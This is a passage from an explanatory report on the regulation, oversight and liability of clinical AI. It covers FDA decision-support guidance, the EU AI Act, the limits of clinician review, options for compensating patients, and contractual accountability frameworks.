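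Once doctors check only a sample of prescriptions, some faulty ones will reach patients before a doctor reviews one. With a random 10% sample, an average of nine faulty prescriptions reach patients first, and with a 5% sample, 19 do. These averages don't depend on how rare the fault is, but a rarer fault takes longer to find. Reports from patients and pharmacists may reveal some problems sooner, particularly because Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from its software.

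The software may also change after doctors have checked it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who advises Utah, warned of this in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget describes her concern as "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. The extra approvals would be for cases that the earlier version sent to a doctor, so that version's record of approvals would provide little evidence about them.

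## What the law requires and who answers for the remaining errors

Ordinary law applies to clinical AI, except under special arrangements such as Utah's pilots. In the United States, that law treats some software differently if a clinician can check the basis of its advice.

### When US software escapes device review

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell this software without going through the FDA. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

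1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

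The fourth criterion is the closest US law comes to the explanation view. It matters mainly for risk scores and language models, because image readers such as BoneView fail the first criterion however good their explanations are.

The FDA set out how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding. To meet the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that makers tell clinicians:

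- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter
- in plain language, its general method, the data behind it and its results in clinical studies
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data.

The FDA expects this of all such software, even if the algorithm is complex or secret. Most of the list describes the system as a whole, much like Theunissen and Browning's institutional explanation, but the agency also wants some account of each recommendation. In one of its examples, software reads a woman's record and her latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and summarised its performance. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of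 the development and validation data, or the key variables that influenced each recommendation.

Software also fails to qualify if it is meant for urgent decisions, because a clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review anything. The table gives examples from the guidance and from Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by two FDA officials.

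| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure by matching the record to named guidelines | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives one answer, but only one is clinically appropriate |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |
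| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Urgent, and gives a specific output |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram from undisclosed inputs | Device | Clinician cannot review the basis |

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter about software that gives a single answer. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept one answer without question than to accept the top item on a list. It also counted any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the new guidance omits the statement about risk scores. Under the new policy, the FDA will not enforce device requirements for some single-answer software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other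 criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the agency could start enforcing those requirements without a new law.

The FDA also moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. This makes little practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is a device. More importantly, makers can now describe their general method at a level of detail that suits the user, and put the most useful information first. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the old disclosure demands almost impossible to meet, and expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the new demands.

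Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, still question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. A score for long-term heart risk can now reach clinicians without the FDA seeing any evidence of its accuracy.

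### Review by the clinician or by the regulator

Software that fails any of the criteria needs FDA review as a device, unless the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules. In that review, performance data can replace an explanation, as they largely did for the eye disease system IDx-DR.

US law therefore uses explanation mostly as a substitute for review by the regulator. Someone is supposed to check the software under either route, but the exempt route depends on clinicians noticing bad advice, which they often failed to do in the experiments described earlier. The fourth criterion also concerns what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to count how many planted errors clinicians catch. The device route has a weakness too. Lin and colleagues found that public summaries of devices often leave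 out even the sample size.

Language models fit this scheme badly, and none of the FDA's examples is a model that answers open-ended medical questions. A clinician can review the papers such a model cites and the argument it writes. But the written argument can omit what caused the answer, and the guidance does not settle whether a sound argument counts as the "basis" of a recommendation that the model reached in another way. Whether the cited papers support the advice probably matters more for the patient.

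### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The main duties relevant to opaque models are these:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maker | Make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly |
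| 14 | Maker | Design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Maker | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and declare the measures and results |
| 26 | Hospital | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, interprets the law as requiring understandable explanations of outputs. The wording of Article 13 is weaker, requiring only that users be able to interpret an output and that the instructions describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain it. A clearly presented probability with a known error rate might be enough.

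Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only when the system's use is on a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage and decisions about access to public health services, but leaves out most diagnostic devices. Where the right applies, the hospital has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it could often do this without tracing the model's reasoning. EU data protection law adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions.

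The Act's most definite requirement is human oversight. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies this requirement to software that rules out prostate cancer on scans. The software already sends uncertain scans to a person. The Act would also require that users can override the software's other decisions, for instance when the image is poor. Existing EU device law has no such specific requirement.

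These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the separate list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to delay improvements, although device law still applies in the meantime.

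MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the device makers' industry body wanted a single set of rules under device law, without the Act's separate requirements, but that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies warned in September that a reform of device law could still take medical products out of the Act.

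The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, applies general device law to medical AI. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale in Great Britain. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Until February 2026, the commission invited evidence on how to divide responsibility among companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

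None of these general rules sets a maximum error rate. The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy, and the FDA considers performance goals for each product.

### The clinician as the safeguard

Regulators usually rely on clinicians to catch the errors that remain. Two medical journals published criticisms of this arrangement in 2026. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, May 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it and the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated and the specialist may be sued.

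Suppose one in ten such flags is right. A doctor who overrides ten of them spares nine people a biopsy but risks a lawsuit over the tenth, while a doctor who orders all ten biopsies is unlikely to be sued. Making clinicians liable for overriding AI therefore encourages them to follow it, which defeats the purpose of having them check it.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet* in June, calls this kind of oversight more symbolic than real. It argues that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no clinician sees, that a single reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians lack the time to question outputs. The problem is worst in poorer countries, where one clinician may care for very many patients. Hardian Health, a consultancy, argues in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that makers use the clinician's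 check to shift risk from their products onto users.

Review can even add errors when a model is accurate. Suppose reviewers catch half of a model's mistakes but also overturn 2% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 5,000 cases.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 580 |
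| 2% | 100 | 50 | 98 | 148 |

With the better model, review helps only if clinicians overturn fewer than about 1% of correct outputs. The figures are invented, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) similarly notes that language models alone can outperform people who have access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks. Such tasks leave out much of clinical practice, and radiologists and software did well together in the breast screening trial described earlier.

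### Conditions for real oversight

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen to keep clinicians' oversight but set conditions for it. Under the proposal, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Hospitals would build these conditions into every stage of the system's life, from purchase to retirement.

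Before relying on a clinician's review, a hospital can check that the clinician has the knowledge, time and authority to do it, and can still intervene. A doctor who receives a score from a secret model, with no figures on how it performs in patients of different ages, lacks the knowledge. A radiologist whose employer expects twice as many readings after buying the software may lack the time. A nurse who needs a consultant's permission to ignore an alert lacks the authority, and a doctor who learns of a prescription after the patient has taken the drug can no longer intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable, which is harder if they have stopped practising the skills they would need.

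These four conditions seem necessary but may not be sufficient. Clinicians in the heat-map experiment were free to reject the biased predictions, yet their accuracy still fell. A hospital that meets all four should still measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited tasks for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators and hospitals to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work where there are few clinicians. This would require much stronger evidence of the system's own error rate, since nobody could count on a reviewer to catch its errors.

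### The case for keeping clinicians responsible

Clinicians have information that a model does not. A patient may look much sicker than the record suggests, or mention a symptom that nobody has written down. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* reports Bakken's argument that clinical reasoning is too complex, and too dependent on each patient's context, to leave people out. The review adds that healthcare accountability rules require qualified individuals to be responsible. *Clinical AI in Radiology* likewise says the final interpretation should stay with the radiologist.

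Holding clinicians responsible also gives them a reason to check a model's output carefully. If a doctor could never be blamed for following a model, an obviously impossible dose might reach the patient more often. A harmed patient can also question a named doctor far more easily than a software company. Patients seem to value having a responsible doctor. In an international survey that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites, 92.3% considered it necessary for a specialist to oversee AI used in endoscopy.

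Some of the organisations that defend doctors against claims also favour a final human check. One of them, Medical Protection, has a framework in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off the AI's outputs, according to Medical Brief. *Beyond Automation* objects to allocating responsibility merely by having a human sign off at the end.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if clinicians answer only for what they could reasonably have noticed. A doctor who prescribes penicillin on a model's advice, without reading the allergy in the patient's record, has made an ordinary mistake. But the doctor could not have known that last week's update had made the model worse for patients over 80. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility similarly. It makes developers responsible for stating a system's limits and validating updates, hospitals for local testing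 and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for their own patient.

### Who pays when nobody was careless

A tolerable error rate creates a problem for this division of responsibility, because a patient can be harmed when nobody is at fault. For example, an autonomous system might miss a diabetic woman's eye disease while working as well as it did in its trial. Even if her doctor reasonably relied on an authorised test, the clinic used it correctly, and the maker had published the miss rate, she may still lose some of her sight.

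| Who bears the cost of errors | Would she be compensated? | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, if negligent | Probably not | Careful records and extra tests, and sometimes following AI for protection |
| Maker, if the product was defective | Perhaps not, since it performed as promised | Good testing and honest labelling |
| Maker, for every harmful error | Yes | Fewer costly errors, but also avoiding high-risk patients |
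| Hospital, if it failed to test or monitor | Probably not | Local testing, monitoring and enough staff |
| Compensation fund, without proof of fault | Yes | Reporting of errors, but little improvement if every maker pays the same |

The maker is usually best placed to fix the model. For this reason, the American Medical Association's policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and insure against them. Having to pay for every harmful miss would give makers a clear financial reason to improve accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 200 of whom had eye disease, the system missed 26 cases at its measured sensitivity and would miss 50 at the lowest sensitivity that the trial's formal test allowed. Suppose one missed case in 100 leads to sight loss, for which the maker pays $200,000 in compensation. The maker's expected cost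 would be $52 per test at the measured sensitivity and $100 at the lower one.

This rule could also distort the choice of threshold. A maker that paid for missed cases but not for false alarms would profit from flagging almost everyone, and patients and clinics would bear the cost of the unnecessary appointments. The payments would have to reflect the relative harm of the two errors.

Patients who have to prove a defect in an opaque model cannot show what went wrong inside it. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software, lets courts presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It would help someone harmed by a faulty update more than it would help the woman with diabetes, whose test worked as described.

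Making hospitals liable has a different advantage, because they hold the data on patient outcomes that can reveal a failing model. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems. A large hospital could respond to liability by monitoring its models properly, but a small one without the expertise to do so might stop using a tool that was helping its patients.

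A compensation fund deals most directly with errors that nobody could have prevented. New Zealand already compensates people for many treatment injuries without proof of fault, and a tax on each dose funds US compensation for vaccine injuries. A fund for clinical AI could charge makers for each use and charge more for products with worse records. Its rules would still have to define what counts as harm from AI. If the software misses a cancer that most radiologists would also have missed, it is hard to say that the software made the patient worse off.

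No single rule suits every system. *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (2026), published in *Nature*, suggests stages of accountability based on how large a part AI plays in a patient's care. This fits the evidence on oversight fairly well. Clinicians would keep most of the responsibility for a literature search, and the maker would take most of it for an autonomous test. No-fault compensation could cover the remaining errors of autonomous systems, since no clinician reviews their results to protect patients.

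### Stated promises and their enforcement

Liability usually applies after a patient has been harmed. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* proposes a way for hospitals to act sooner. The AI's maker would make three promises, supply evidence for each, and face agreed consequences for breaking them.

| Promise | Evidence | Possible response to a breach |
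|---|---|---|
| Reliability: probabilities match what happens | Sensitivity and similar measures, and calibration | Recalibrate or retrain, find the cause, or suspend use |
| Scope and equity: the system works for the patients it claims to serve | The same measures for each important group | Recalibrate, exclude a group from the stated use, or suspend use |
| Shift and uncertainty: the system signals when cases are unfamiliar | Measures of uncertainty and the rate of abstention | Retrain, check again, or suspend use |

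The maker would produce the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer would verify it. They would repeat the process every year and whenever the model or the patients changed.

One of Kelly's measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% for 800 patients, and 7% of them fall ill. It predicts an average risk of 40% for another 200, and 30% of them fall ill. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

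Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, a prototype that screens patients for treatment in Denmark's national internet-based mental health service. In data from 1,068 patients, its error on a related measure was 4.1%. It could abstain when its uncertainty was higher than in 95% of validation cases. However, Kelly reports uncertainty as negative log-likelihood, which is calculated from the probability the model gave to the true answer, and nobody knows that answer when a new patient arrives. A working system would need another measure, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability among the possible answers.

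Kelly does not say whether 4.1% is good enough, and admits that many of these measures have no accepted threshold. A hospital would instead compare the model's performance with its initial performance. Local procedures might define a breach as a statistically significant rise in calibration error above that baseline.

This makes a promise against decline enforceable, but it does not limit the error rate. A model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when it arrived, and continued to do so, would not breach the promise. Whether a decline is statistically significant also depends on the number of patients. As the earlier monitoring example showed, a small hospital could miss a large decline. A hospital group with 5,000 sepsis cases would usually detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 78.5%, even though a fall that small might not matter much.

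Another gap in the promise on equity is that a maker can repair a breach by excluding the group for whom the model works badly. Excluding these patients is safer than using it on them, but they fall further behind if the model helps everyone else.

Hospitals could close most of these gaps by writing numbers into the purchase contract. For example, a hospital could require the maker to suspend a model if there is 95% confidence that it misses more than 15% of cases. The contract would also need to specify the reference standard, the minimum number of cases and an independent person to count the errors. Choosing the 15% limit would still require the judgements about harm and existing care described earlier.

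Regulation already contains parts of such an agreement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a maker to declare its system's accuracy, which could serve as a promised figure. In the US, at least for updates, there can also be a numerical limit on errors and a consequence for exceeding it. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device. According to Kelly, the maker must say in advance how it will test each change and what results would be acceptable, and should not release an update that fails.

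Even a precise contract would mainly protect the hospital. Kelly uses "contractual" to mean an agreement about governance, and says the agreement does not define liability. If a model exceeded its limit, the hospital could switch it off or withhold payment, but a patient whose disease it had already missed would need a separate right to compensation.
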